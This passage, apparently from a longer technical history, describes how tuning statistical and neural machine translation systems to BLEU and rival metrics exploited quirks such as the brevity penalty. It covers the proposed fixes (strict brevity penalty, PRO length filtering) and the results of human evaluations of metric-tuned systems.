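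Suppose the references for two documents have 100 words each, and a system produces 110 words for the first document and 90 for the second. If the second translation is scored alone, its brevity penalty is e^(1 − 100/90), or 0.89. If the two translations are scored together, the output and the references both total 200 words, so there is no penalty. A system can gain from this if the first document is easier to translate. Extra words in that document have a good chance of matching a reference, while many of the words the system leaves out of the harder document would have matched nothing.

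Chiang and colleagues found a system that did this by accident. They used MERT to tune one Arabic-to-English system on newswire, one on weblogs and one on a mixture of both. They then translated a mixed test set twice, first with the mixed system and then with the system tuned on each document's genre. In the table, a length of 1 means the output is as long as the shortest references, which is how NIST defined reference length at the time.

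| Test text | Mixed system: BLEU | Mixed system: length | Specialists: BLEU | Specialists: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newswire | 47.9 | 1.14 | 51.1 | 0.98 |
| Weblogs | 16.3 | 0.87 | 16.8 | 0.95 |
| Both together | 31.5 | 0.97 | 30.4 | 0.96 |

The mixed system scored lower on BLEU in each genre but 1.1 points higher on the two combined. It did not have to distinguish the genres to do this. It produced about 1.35 English words per Arabic word in both, which was long for newswire and short for weblogs, where the references had 1.52.

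No human judge compared these translations, so only BLEU indicates that the mixed system was worse on each genre. Three other metrics scored its newswire output higher than the specialist's. The experiment still shows that BLEU can be inconsistent, since a developer who followed the combined score would have chosen the system with the lower BLEU score on both halves.

The same pooling made a common significance test unreliable. The sign test replaces one sentence of system A's output with system B's version, recomputes BLEU, and repeats this for every sentence to see whether the score rises more often than it falls. Chiang and colleagues had two versions of a system, one scoring 29.6 with output 2% too long and the other scoring 29.3 with output 3% too short. By this test, each version was significantly better than the other. This happened because a shorter sentence can improve precision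 without incurring BLEU's brevity penalty when the surrounding text is too long, while a longer sentence reduces the penalty when the surrounding text is too short.

The most worrying case was letting systems skip source words. Many developers allowed this because some Chinese particles have no English counterpart, and they tuned the weight on skipping along with the system's other weights. When one Chinese-to-English system was allowed to skip words, it skipped 7.7% of those in the test set, and its BLEU score rose from 39.3 to 40.1. Some of the gain may have been genuine, because the number of matching n-grams also rose. But the system also dropped words it could translate. It translated a headline about urban construction attracting foreign investment in Qinghai as "become new foreign investment hotspot", leaving out both the construction and the place.

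As a control, the researchers allowed the system to skip only whole sentences. Skipping a sentence cannot make its translation more fluent, and this system could not move the lost information elsewhere. After tuning, it left out 10.2% of the development text and 8.6% of the test text. Its translation was obviously worse than that of the system that translated everything, but its test score of 39.1 was not significantly below the other system's 39.3.

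### The strict brevity penalty

Chiang and colleagues proposed a small repair. When adding up the output lengths, the program counts each sentence as no longer than its reference:

BP = e^(1 − r/c′), where c′ = Σᵢ min(cᵢ, rᵢ) and r = Σᵢ rᵢ

Here cᵢ and rᵢ are the lengths of sentence i in the output and in the reference. If each document in the earlier example were a single sentence, c′ would be 100 + 90 = 190, and the penalty would be 0.95 instead of 1, because extra words in one sentence no longer make up for missing words in another.

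The revised score, BLEU-SBP, worked on all the problem cases. The two versions in the sign test no longer differed significantly. When the researchers retuned the Arabic systems to BLEU-SBP, the specialist systems scored slightly higher on each genre and on both together. Retuning also cut whole-sentence skipping in the development text from 10.2% to 0.02%. When allowed to skip individual words, the system still skipped about 5% of them, but this no longer raised the test score significantly.

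BLEU-SBP also agreed better than BLEU with human judgements of the systems translating into English at WMT 2007, with an average rank correlation of 0.72 compared with 0.67. But Chiang and colleagues had good reason to distrust such figures. They had designed a second metric that subtracted points for inserted words that had no counterpart in the reference. When they changed it to add points for those words instead, its correlation rose from 0.72 to 0.79, even though a system tuned to that version could raise its score without limit by adding junk words. The correlation did not reveal this flaw because none of the WMT systems had done this, so the researchers suggested including a few deliberately bad systems with very short or very long output in such tests.

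China's national evaluation adopted the strict penalty. In *Introduction to China's CWMT2008 Machine Translation Evaluation*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues reported the same contradictory sign test. They also deleted 10% of the words from a copy of one of the four human reference translations. The shortened copy kept a perfect BLEU score under NIST's shortest-reference definition, but scored 0.90 under IBM's original closest-reference definition and 0.89 with the strict penalty.

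Rule-based systems generally lost less under the stricter penalty than statistical ones did, which Zhao and colleagues attributed partly to the statistical systems' training for BLEU. The statistical system with the highest BLEU score for Chinese-to-English news produced 21,524 words, while the shortest of the four references had 25,222. This system scored 28.1 BLEU and a rule-based one 22.8, but in a human check of 20 sentences, the rule-based system averaged 3.7 for adequacy and the statistical one 3.0. The stricter penalty narrowed the BLEU gap by about a point but did not change the order.

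BLEU-SBP was the main metric of the Chinese evaluation by 2013, and it still underrated rule-based translation. *Review and Analysis of China Workshop on Machine Translation 2013 Evaluation* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2014) reported a score of 0.22 for a rule-based system and 0.34 for a statistical one, although the judges preferred the rule-based system for both faithfulness and fluency. The rank correlation between BLEU-SBP and faithfulness was 0.33 with the rule-based system included and 0.91 without it. Some of the rule-based system's output contained alternative words in brackets, but removing them raised its score by only about half a point. BLEU-SBP fixed how BLEU counts length but not how it matches words, which is the source of the bias that Callison-Burch and colleagues found.

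The old penalty remained in use elsewhere. NIST (2008) again used BLEU as its official metric. According to the change log of its scoring program, *mteval v13a*, version 13 made a more modest correction by switching the default from the shortest reference to the closest in length. The program offers only these two options, and both still add up lengths over the whole test set, so a long sentence can compensate for a short one.

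### Short translations from an approximate score

Any algorithm that maximises BLEU well enough can run into the problems described so far. PRO, which tunes by comparing pairs of candidates, had length problems of its own that lowered BLEU. Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel (2012), in *Optimizing for Sentence-Level BLEU+1 Yields Short Translations*, tuned Arabic-to-English systems on three development sets. The output was 2% to 5% shorter than the references with PRO, but within half a percent of their length with MERT.

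The main cause was BLEU+1, the single-sentence score that PRO uses as a substitute for BLEU. In the version tested, BLEU+1 adds one to both the matches and the totals for every n-gram length, which helps short candidates most. For example, a five-word candidate contains two 4-grams and a ten-word candidate contains seven. If none of them match, the smoothed 4-gram precisions are 1/3 and 1/8, so the shorter candidate scores much higher. The extra match is also equivalent to an extra word in the reference, but the brevity penalty still uses the reference's original length. BLEU+1 therefore gives precision more weight relative to the brevity penalty than BLEU does.

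Scoring sentences separately made this worse. BLEU pools lengths across sentences, so long translations can balance short ones. BLEU+1 scores each sentence alone, so each tends to stay slightly short and the shortfalls add up. Chiang and colleagues had found the opposite problem, that pooling lengths lets a system neglect some sentences.

PRO did well at the task its designers had set. On one set of transcribed talks, its output had a higher average sentence-level BLEU score than MERT's (32.0 against 31.6) but a lower ordinary BLEU score (27.0 against 27.2). This mismatch was between BLEU and an approximation of it, separate from any mismatch between BLEU and translation quality.

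The simplest fix was to add one to the reference length in the brevity penalty as well. This brought the output to within about 1% of the right length on all three development sets and raised test BLEU by 0.65, 0.20 and 0.04 points. The researchers could not recommend one fix for every dataset, because some combinations made the output too long. They advised developers to try several and keep whichever brought the output closest to the length of the references. Moses, an open-source translation toolkit, already had a cruder option to run a few rounds of MERT after PRO to correct the length.

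### Bad examples that took over the tuning

Smoothing matters less in long sentences because adding one to a larger count changes it less. Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel therefore tuned PRO on only the longer half of a development set, expecting this to help with the length problem. *A Tale about PRO and Monsters* (2013) reported that test BLEU was about three points lower than with MERT.

For each sentence, PRO keeps the 50 candidate pairs with the largest differences in BLEU+1. In the first round, the better candidates in these pairs averaged 45.2 words and the worse ones 44.6, so the classifier favoured longer output. The decoder then produced translations that were far too long, and by the third round the worse candidates averaged 261 words and had a BLEU+1 score of about 2 out of 100. Any decent translation scores far higher than one of these "monsters", so pairs of the two filled the 50 places.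 These pairs taught the classifier to avoid gibberish but not how to choose between two plausible translations. PRO merges the candidates from every round, so the monsters stayed in the lists.

Keeping the bad candidates helps MERT's search recover from bad early rounds. To find out whether PRO's problem came from its score or from the algorithm, Nakov and colleagues swapped the scores of PRO and MIRA, as they had done in 2012. The length figures below are for the development set of talks in the 2012 study, and the BLEU figures are for the 2013 test after tuning on long sentences.

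| Algorithm | Score it optimised | Output length relative to references (2012) | Test BLEU (2013) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MERT | BLEU | 1.005 | 47.5 |
| MIRA | BLEU, pooled with other sentences | 1.002 | 47.8 |
| MIRA | BLEU+1 | 0.983 | 47.6 |
| PRO | BLEU, pooled with other sentences | 1.000 | 21.4 |
| PRO | BLEU+1 | 0.958 | 44.6 |

The output was too short mostly because of the score. Both PRO and MIRA produced short translations with BLEU+1, and neither did with pooled BLEU. PRO's translations were shorter than MIRA's, so the way PRO chooses pairs may have contributed. The collapse on long sentences came from the algorithm, because MIRA did well with either score and a better score made PRO much worse.

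The smoothing repair from 2012 recovered only about one of the three lost points and left the monsters in place. Filtering the pairs worked better: rejecting those whose lengths differed by more than ten words raised test BLEU to 48.0, and a limit of five words gave 48.1. Choosing pairs at random also removed the monsters, but many random pairs differ too little to be informative, so the score fell slightly on the full development set, where PRO had worked normally. Nakov and colleagues recommended the length limit as a default for all PRO users. Two years later they still distinguished their repaired version from ordinary PRO in their experiments, which suggests that the limit had not become standard.

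### Learning the translators' habits

MERT's output had the right length for the development set, but not necessarily for other text. Some translators use more words than others, often as a matter of style. Guzmán, Nakov and Vogel (2015), in *Analyzing Optimization for Statistical Machine Translation*, called the number of reference words per source word "verbosity" and tested how far tuned systems copied it. They tuned on the shortest half, the middle half and the longest half of the sentences in each of four Arabic-to-English and four Spanish-to-English development sets.

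With MERT, the correlation between the verbosity of the tuning set (its number of target words per source word) and the verbosity of the system's output was 0.98. It stayed between 0.95 and 0.98 when the systems translated new test sets. MERT had in effect learned a fixed ratio from whoever translated the tuning set. With the repaired PRO, the correlation on the tuning sets was only 0.44. The length of the source sentences also affected PRO, which tended to produce translations that were too short after tuning on short sentences and too long after tuning on long ones.

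This made the choice of tuning sentences surprisingly important. Guzmán and colleagues tuned on either the least verbose or the most verbose half of the Arabic development sets. With multiple references, MERT's average test score was 47.9 after tuning on the least verbose half and 50.3 after tuning on the most verbose, while PRO's scores were 47.6 and 50.8. These differences are larger than many published improvements, and they required no change to the phrase table or the language model. For Spanish, the difference was less than one point.

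A developer could even hide a fault in the optimiser by choosing different tuning data. In one Arabic test with a single reference, ordinary PRO scored 28.9 BLEU after tuning on the full development set. Correcting its smoothing raised the score to 29.4, while tuning uncorrected PRO on only the longer half of the sentences raised it to 29.5. Both changes made the output longer and reduced the brevity penalty.

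For MERT, Guzmán and colleagues recommended a tuning set whose sentences are about as long as those in the test set, or longer if the developer cannot see the test set in advance. For PRO, they recommended verbose references. This advice helps developers raise BLEU scores, but the researchers did not have readers judge whether the longer translations were better. They worried that a lucky choice of tuning data could overshadow real advances in translation models. They called for controlled evaluations, which the field did not yet have, that would match tuning and test sets on length, verbosity and other properties.

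## What happened when the same system was tuned to other metrics

Och assumed that tuning to a metric that agrees better with human judges gives better translations. By 2010 researchers could test this properly, because several newer metrics matched human rankings more closely than BLEU did. In a fair test, researchers keep the phrase table, language model and development set the same, change only the metric, and ask people which output they prefer.

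### TER and METEOR

Translation edit rate (TER) and METEOR were two of BLEU's main rivals. TER is word error rate with one extra kind of edit, which moves a block of words at once. Turning "this morning he left early" into "he left early this morning" takes only one move, so the TER is 20%, compared with a word error rate of 80%. A later version, TERp, also matches word stems, synonyms and paraphrases, and lets its designers adjust the weight of each edit to fit human judgements.

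METEOR pairs each word of the output with a word of the reference. It looks for identical words first, then words with the same stem, then synonyms. Precision P is the share of output words that have a partner, and recall R is the share of reference words that do. The score is

METEOR = PR / (αP + (1 − α)R) × (1 − γ(chunks / matches)^β)

A chunk is a run of matched words in the same order in both texts, so the second factor penalises scrambled output. METEOR's designers chose α, β and γ so that its scores would agree with human judgements. The standard English version has α = 0.8, and a "ranking" version, fitted to WMT's 2007 human rankings, has α = 0.95.

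With α that close to 1, the score depends almost entirely on recall. If an output reproduces a ten-word reference exactly and then adds ten words that don't match it, P is 0.5 and R is 1. The first factor is still 0.95 in the ranking version, whereas it would be 0.67 with α = 0.5.

### BLEU against its rivals

Cer, Manning and Jurafsky (2010), in *The Best Lexical Metric for Phrase-Based Statistical MT System Optimization*, used MERT to tune a Chinese-to-English system with 14 weights and an Arabic-to-English system with 16. They tuned each system to more than a dozen metrics or versions of metrics, using the same series of random restarts each time. The table gives some of the Chinese test scores.

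| Tuned to | BLEU | TER (lower is better) | METEOR (standard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 31.8 | 76.8 | 43.3 |
| NIST's variant of BLEU | 31.7 | 75.2 | 43.1 |
| TER | 28.8 | 71.3 | 38.7 |
| METEOR, standard | 30.0 | 84.7 | 44.7 |
| METEOR, ranking version | 30.7 | 82.7 | 44.6 |
| METEOR with α = 0.5 | 32.0 | 74.9 | 42.8 |

Systems did best on the family of metrics used to tune them. Tuning to standard METEOR instead of BLEU raised METEOR by 1.4 points but worsened TER by eight. Most of the increase in TER disappeared when the researchers set METEOR's α to 0.5, which suggests that the heavy weight on recall had caused it.

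For the human test, workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, compared pairs of outputs for 200 sentences in each language pair. Three workers judged each pair of outputs, and a weighted majority vote decided which was better. In Chinese, they preferred BLEU-tuned output to TERp-tuned output by 57.5% to 42.5%. In Arabic, they preferred BLEU-tuned output to output tuned to ranking METEOR by 62% to 38%. In earlier studies, both TERp and ranking METEOR had matched human judgments better than BLEU had.

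These were two of the three significant results among 25 comparisons. The third was a win for ranking METEOR over TERp in Chinese, by 60% to 40%. Neither of BLEU's wins clearly held in the other language. TERp was level with BLEU in Arabic, and BLEU's lead over ranking METEOR in Chinese was not significant. About one in 25 comparisons should pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. After a strict correction for this (dividing 5% by 25), only BLEU's Arabic win over ranking METEOR remains significant.

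Chance variation in tuning may also have hurt the TERp result. When Cer and colleagues repeated the Chinese tuning five times, the BLEU scores of the TERp-tuned systems had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, compared with 0.3 for the BLEU-tuned ones. That instability is a good practical reason not to tune to TERp, but it makes a comparison of single systems hard to interpret.

The researchers considered several reasons why a good metric might be a bad tuning target. MERT might exploit a flaw in the metric, such as METEOR's weak penalty for extra words. Good weights might be harder to find, or might not carry over to new text. Or the system might lack the features needed to produce translations that the metric scores highly. For example, TER's block moves improve its agreement with human judgments, but tuning to TER gave much the same results as tuning to word error rate. Phrase-based systems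 had little control over long-distance word order, so adjusting their weights could not take advantage of the difference between the two metrics.

METEOR's developers released separate versions for evaluation and tuning. For *Meteor 1.3* (Denkowski and Lavie, 2011), they tuned an Urdu-to-English system three times to each version and averaged the scores. On news text, tuning to the ranking version gave a BLEU score of 19.3 and a TER of 95, while tuning to BLEU gave 23.7 and 72. Tuning to a balanced version, with α = 0.5 and equal weight on content words and function words such as "the", gave 24.9 and 70.

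Denkowski and Lavie explained that designers fit evaluation metrics to the output of finished systems, most tuned to BLEU. These systems rarely pad their translations, so a metric can fail to penalize padding without losing any correlation with human judgement. During tuning, however, MERT searches among candidate translations that humans never ranked. Chiang and colleagues had encountered the same problem with a metric that rewarded junk words. But nobody judged the Urdu translations by hand, so the case for the balanced version rested on other automatic scores.

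### Three metrics that beat it

Other researchers did find that tuning to metrics other than BLEU could produce translations people preferred. Birch and Osborne designed LRscore to measure word order better than BLEU does. *PORT* (Chen, Kuhn and Larkin, 2012) reports that judges preferred LRscore-tuned output 52.5% of the time and BLEU-tuned output 43.9% of the time.

*Better Evaluation Metrics Lead to Better Machine Translation* (Liu, Dahlmeier and Ng, 2011) reported larger gains with the TESLA family of metrics. The simpler version, TESLA-M, compares n-grams as BLEU does but gives partial credit for synonyms, reduces the weight of function words, and gives recall as much weight as standard METEOR does. TESLA-F adds paraphrases and a language model score, with weights fitted to human judgements. Liu et al. tuned a hierarchical system to translate French, Spanish and German into English.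 Four judges per language pair ranked the outputs for 200 sentences.

Chen and colleagues designed the metric PORT for tuning. It combines precision, recall and a measure of word order with penalties for output that is too short or too long, including Chiang and colleagues' strict brevity penalty. Adding that penalty to BLEU alone made no difference in their experiments. Human judges compared 300 pairs of translations and preferred the PORT-tuned one 136 times and the BLEU-tuned one 98 times, with 66 ties.

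| New metric | Translation into English from | Preferred new metric's output | Preferred BLEU's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| TESLA-M | French | 52% | 29% |
| TESLA-M | Spanish | 51% | 31% |
| TESLA-M | German | 37% | 28% |
| PORT | Chinese, large training corpus | 46% | 30% |
| PORT | Chinese, small training corpus | 39% | 37% |
| PORT | German | 60% | 30% |
| PORT | French | 33% | 40% |

TESLA's advantage was smallest for German, where PORT's was largest, and PORT had no advantage for French. The German figures are weak in both studies, because PORT's come from 57 sentences and TESLA's judges barely agreed with each other (kappa was 0.10, against 0.53 for French). The judges' preference for TESLA in German could reach the reported significance level only if the test counted four votes on the same sentence as independent. TESLA's French and Spanish margins are wide enough to be significant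 without that assumption.

The designers of each metric also ran the test that favoured it. In the PORT study, 14 colleagues judged the translations, and the researchers discarded the answers of the four who differed most from the rest. They also kept only sentences that at least one system had translated fairly well, because the judges objected to choosing between two bad translations. The researchers thought this selection might have counted slightly against PORT, since its advantage seemed larger on harder text.

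TESLA's gains came with much longer output, about 26.5 words per sentence, compared with 22.4 for BLEU and 22 for the human translations. In the examples that Liu and colleagues printed, the extra words contribute some meaning and are not just the padding that METEOR encouraged. The BLEU-tuned system wrote "but the expense of a debt of the state", and the TESLA-M-tuned one wrote "but at the expense of a greater debt of the state". The BLEU-tuned output was almost exactly the right length on average but still dropped necessary words. TESLA-tuned systems also handled function words well, even though TESLA gives them little weight. Liu and his co-authors suggested that the metric left the choice of those words to the language model.

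### Outside tests at WMT

The WMT organisers set up a more neutral test by asking metric developers to tune one fixed Urdu-to-English system and hand in the resulting weights (call for WMT's *Invitation-only Task*, 2011). They supplied the decoder, the models, a development set with four references and a MERT program. *Findings of the 2011 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Koehn and colleagues, 2011) reported how human judges assessed the outputs, alongside those of two BLEU-tuned baselines.

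| Tuned to | Share of comparisons won or tied | Share won outright |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, four references | 0.79 | 0.28 |
| BLEU, one reference | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| METEOR, balanced version | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| CDER | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| SemPOS/BLEU | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| DCP | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| TESLA-F | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| ROSE | 0.05 | 0.00 |

ROSE's output was far too long and full of errors, which the organisers thought might be due to a software fault. Only three of the 21 pairings among the other seven systems showed a significant difference, even at a lenient 10% threshold. BLEU beat TESLA-F and CDER, and SemPOS/BLEU beat TESLA-F. Judges called 47% of the comparisons between systems a tie, more than twice the usual rate for European languages. TESLA-F ranked next to last when ties counted as successes but near the top when only wins counted, so its rank means little.

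Callison-Burch and colleagues offered two explanations. The new metrics may not yet have been good enough to justify abandoning BLEU for tuning, or the Urdu translations may have been too poor for judges to tell apart. The second explanation would also account for TESLA's better results on European languages.

WMT returned to the question in 2015 and 2016 with translation between Czech and English, this time letting entrants change the tuning algorithm as well as the metric. The results of WMT's *translation task* (2015) divide nine tuned versions of the Czech-to-English system into just two groups that judges could tell apart. The versions tuned to METEOR and to MEANT, a metric that compares sentence meaning, were in the lower group. BLEU-tuned versions were in both.

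The 2016 round used a much larger system, with a phrase table built from 44 million sentence pairs. *Results of the WMT16 Tuning Shared Task* (Jawaid, Kamran and colleagues, 2016) reports scores for six Czech-to-English versions, based on pairwise human judgements. Changing only the algorithm, from MERT to a batch form of MIRA, moved the BLEU-tuned system from last place (0.000) to first (0.114). Systems tuned to MEANT (0.073) and to another newer metric, BEER (0.032), came in between. From English to Czech, the two algorithms differed by only 0.009, and seven of the ten entries scored between 0.127 and 0.160. The other three had broken down, with BLEU scores of 8 or less.

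The choice of optimiser therefore mattered at least as much as the choice of metric in one translation direction, and neither mattered much in the other. Jawaid and colleagues recommended MIRA with BLEU. They also suspected that adjusting a handful of weights could no longer change the output of such a large system very much. If so, the task could reveal little about which metric is the best one to tune to, because no metric could have had much effect.

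### Several metrics at once

If MERT exploits the weaknesses of the metric it optimises, adding a second metric with different weaknesses might limit this. The simplest way is to average two scores. *Optimising Multiple Metrics with MERT* (Servan and Schwenk, 2011) added an option to the Moses toolkit to minimise (TER − BLEU)/2, and tested it without human judges. On a French-to-English test, tuning to this average raised BLEU from 30.2 to 30.4 and lowered TER from 51.6 to 51.4, compared with tuning to BLEU alone. Tuning to TER alone improved TER to 50.6 but lowered BLEU by 0.8. For Arabic, however, tuning to TER alone generally did as well as the average or better.

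Averaging metrics requires a weight for each one, and nobody knows the right weights in advance. In 2012, Duh and colleagues instead looked for Pareto-optimal solutions, where no metric can improve without another getting worse. The developer must then choose among several equally valid systems. *Multi-Metric Optimization Using Ensemble Tuning* (Sankaran, Sarkar and Duh, 2013) avoids this choice by keeping a separate set of model weights for each metric and having the decoder combine the scores from all the sets for every candidate translation.

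On an Arabic-to-English test, tuning to a combination of BLEU, METEOR and a word-order metric called RIBES raised BLEU from 36.1 to 36.4. Adding TER as a fourth metric lowered it to 35.9. The researchers suspected that no set of weights could score well on all four.

Sankaran and colleagues then had three people correct the output for 100 sentences until it matched the meaning of the reference as closely as possible. The number of edits per word (HTER) was 0.346 for the system tuned to three metrics, 0.361 for the one tuned to BLEU alone and 0.370 for the one tuned to METEOR alone. When they used BLEU to score the same output against the corrected versions, the system tuned to METEOR alone came first. They attributed that result to chance, but with 100 sentences, chance could equally explain the difference in HTER.

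### People inside the loop

A more direct remedy is to put human judgement into MERT itself, but MERT has to score too many candidates for people to judge each one. In 2009 Zaidan and Callison-Burch proposed RYPT, a metric that uses human judgements of short stretches of text instead of whole sentences. Candidates for the same sentence share much of their wording, so one judgement can apply to many of them.

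Cer and colleagues expected people to prefer RYPT-tuned output to the output of any system in their study, though they warned that its success would still depend on the system's features. WMT's 2011 task would have been a natural place to test this, but RYPT was not among the entries.

### Good for evaluation, good as a target

Ranking METEOR is the clearest case of a metric that was better than BLEU for evaluation but worse as a tuning target. The cause of its flaw is known, and changing one parameter largely removed the flaw. PORT's system-level correlation with human judgement on WMT data for translation into English was 0.80, barely above BLEU's 0.79 and below METEOR's 0.83, yet people preferred the translations produced by tuning to PORT over those produced by tuning to BLEU. TESLA did well in both roles, at least in its designers' own tests. Correlation with human judgement on existing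 systems was therefore a poor guide to how well a metric would work as a tuning target, and Och's assumption was unsafe without a separate test.

The human tests were mostly too small to show which metric was best. Suppose people prefer one system's output 55% of the time, which is roughly LRscore's advantage with ties excluded. A test with 200 sentences, like the one on Mechanical Turk, would detect that preference only about one time in three. Detecting it four times in five would take more than 600 sentences, and more still if judges often call a tie. Many of the differences reported as insignificant in these studies could therefore have been either real or due to chance.

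## Training neural systems with BLEU as the reward

MERT and its successors tuned a small set of weights, which limited how much quality could fall as the score rose. Neural translation removed that limit because training adjusts all of a network's millions of parameters, so a network trained for BLEU could in principle learn almost any behavior that raises the score. From 2015, several groups trained networks this way, and in a few cases they asked people to judge the results.

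### Word-by-word training and its two mismatches

Developers normally train a neural system by likelihood, one word at a time. For a source sentence x whose reference translation has the words y₁, y₂ and so on, training minimises

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

Each term in the loss is small if the network gives a high probability to the next reference word, given the reference words before it. The loss changes smoothly with the parameters, so ordinary gradient methods can minimise it.

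Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, described two mismatches between this procedure and how people use the finished system. The first, which they called exposure bias, is that the network always continues a human translation during training but continues its own output in use. A single wrong word then puts it in a context unlike any in its training, and further errors tend to follow. The second is that the loss measures how well the network predicts single words, while researchers judge the system by BLEU, which depends on the whole output.

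An earlier remedy dealt only with exposure bias. During training, it sometimes fed the network its own predicted word instead of the reference's word. The target was still the reference's next word, which might not make sense after the network's own words. In an example from Ranzato and colleagues, the reference is "I took a long walk" and the network has produced "I took a walk". The fifth word of the reference is "walk", so training pushes the network to write "walk" again.

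### The gradient of an expected score

As with MERT, the BLEU score of the top translation has no useful gradient. However, a network also defines a probability for every possible translation, and these probabilities change smoothly with the parameters. Researchers therefore optimised the expected score, which is the average score of translations drawn at random according to those probabilities. If r(y) is the score, or reward, of translation y, the expected reward is

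J = Σ p(y | x) r(y)

where the sum covers all possible translations. The reward of a given translation does not depend on the parameters, so only the probabilities contribute to the gradient:

∇J = Σ r(y) ∇p(y | x)

Nobody can compute this sum over every possible translation. But the gradient of a logarithm is ∇log p = ∇p / p, so ∇p can be replaced by p ∇log p:

∇J = Σ p(y | x) r(y) ∇log p(y | x)

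This is an average over translations drawn from the network, so a program can estimate it by drawing one translation and computing r(y) ∇log p(y | x). The estimate is correct on average but very noisy. Subtracting a constant b, called the baseline, from the reward reduces the noise without changing the average, because Σ p(y | x) b ∇log p(y | x) = b ∇Σ p(y | x), and the probabilities always sum to 1. With a step size η, the update to the parameters θ is

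θ ← θ + η (r(y) − b) ∇log p(y | x)

This algorithm is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. It belongs to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its own outputs. The reward can be any number, including a BLEU score or a human rating, because the program never has to differentiate it.

Suppose a sentence has only three possible translations, with rewards of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.3, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The expected reward is 0.5. With 0.5 as the baseline, drawing the best translation makes it more probable, drawing the worst makes it less probable, and drawing the middle one changes nothing. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 would raise the expected reward to 0.83. Without a baseline, every draw would make the drawn translation more probable, even the worst one. The better translations would still gain probability,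 but only over many draws.

### MIXER and actor-critic training

REINFORCE fails if it starts from an untrained network. With a vocabulary of more than 10,000 words, random output almost never matches a reference, so there is almost nothing to reward. Ranzato and colleagues designed MIXER to solve this. It begins with ordinary likelihood training, then applies REINFORCE to the last two or three words of each sentence and likelihood to the rest. The REINFORCE part grows by two or three words in each later round until it covers the whole sentence.

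In a test on German-to-English TED talk subtitles, MIXER scored 20.7 BLEU, compared with 17.7 for likelihood training. Both used greedy search, which chooses the most probable word at each step. The older remedy for exposure bias, which does not use BLEU, scored 20.1 on the same test. Most of MIXER's gain may therefore have come from training the network on its own output rather than from optimizing BLEU.

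The choice of reward clearly affected the output in another of their experiments, on writing news headlines. Likelihood training, the starting point, gave a BLEU score of 8.2, and training for BLEU raised it to 9.3. Training for ROUGE, another overlap metric, lowered the BLEU score to 5.8. ROUGE counts how many of the reference's two-word sequences appear in the output.

Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues (2016) reduced the noise differently in *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction*. They trained a second network, the critic, to estimate the expected final score of the translation network (the actor) after each possible next word. The critic could use the reference translation because it was needed only during training. They then trained the actor to make words with high estimates more probable. To give the critic more frequent feedback, they also divided the reward among the words,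 crediting each with the change in BLEU it caused.

On a large English-to-French task, actor-critic training combined with likelihood raised BLEU from 29.3 to 30.9 with greedy search. It raised BLEU only from 30.7 to 31.1 with beam search, the usual method in practice, which keeps several partial translations at each step. Beam search alone had already provided much of the improvement. On the TED talks, Bahdanau and colleagues noticed that networks trained on their own output improved on new text while improving more slowly, or even getting worse, on the training text. They thought the sampled outputs acted like more varied training data. This made it hard to tell how much the BLEU reward itself contributed. On one version of the task, a noisier method scored slightly higher than theirs.

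### Minimum risk training

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, drew many translations of each sentence and compared them with one another. Let S be the set of sampled translations, y* the reference and Δ(y, y*) a loss, here the negative of a smoothed sentence-level BLEU score. Training minimises the risk, which is the expected loss over the sample, added up over all sentence pairs:

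R = Σ Σ Q(y) Δ(y, y*), where Q(y) = p(y | x)^α / Σ p(y′ | x)^α

The inner sum in R and the sum in the denominator cover only the translations in S. Because the values of Q for a sentence add up to 1, one translation can gain weight only if others lose it, which has much the same effect as a baseline. The exponent α controls how much the network's probabilities affect the weights. Shen and colleagues set it to 0.005, so a translation that is a million times as probable as another under the network gets only about 7% more weight. BLEU fell sharply when α was 0.1. They used up to 100 samples per sentence and added the reference to the set.

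Minimum risk training, applied to a network already trained for likelihood, raised BLEU by 5.2 to 7.2 points on five Chinese-to-English test sets. The gains were 1.4 points for English to French and 1.6 for English to German. Shen and colleagues suggested that Chinese benefited more because its test data had four references per sentence and because Chinese differs more from English than French and German do.

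Training for other metrics worked less well. On the Chinese development set, a network trained for TER had a slightly worse TER than the network trained for BLEU (53.8 compared with 53.5) and a lower BLEU score (30.1 compared with 36.7). Och's systems, by contrast, had generally done best on the metric they were trained for. The researchers thought the difference might arise because their method scores single sentences, while the reported TER covers the whole test set.

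They also asked two people to compare translations of 100 Chinese sentences without knowing which system had produced them. One preferred the BLEU-trained network's version for 54% of the sentences and the likelihood-trained network's for 22%. The other's figures were 53% and 25%. The test was small, but chance is unlikely to explain the margin. In one sentence about a US delegation, the likelihood-trained network translated a mention of two Senate foreign policy assistants as "a chinese foreign office assistant policy assistant". The BLEU-trained network wrote "two senate foreign policy assistants".

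### Google's test with human raters

In 2016 Google tried reinforcement learning on a much stronger system, the one it was preparing for Google Translate. In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) used a related reward called GLEU instead of sentence-level BLEU. GLEU is the smaller of precision and recall, both computed over all sequences of one to four words together. Short output lowers recall, so GLEU needs no brevity penalty.

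"Google's Neural Machine Translation System" (2016) describes a network trained first by likelihood on 36 million English-French sentence pairs, which took about six days on 96 graphics processors, and then by reinforcement learning for about three more days. The reinforcement learning stage used the average reward of 15 sampled translations as the baseline and kept a small likelihood term for stability. It raised English-French BLEU from 38.95 to 39.92, averaged over eight networks. For English to German, BLEU rose by about 0.4 on the development set but fell from 24.67 to 24.60 on the test set.

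For the human test, Google combined eight English-to-French networks into one system, once before reinforcement learning and once after. Raters fluent in both languages saw four translations of each of 500 sentences side by side and scored them from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect).

| English-to-French translation | BLEU | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Best phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
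| Neural, likelihood training only | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural, after reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human reference | – | 4.82 |

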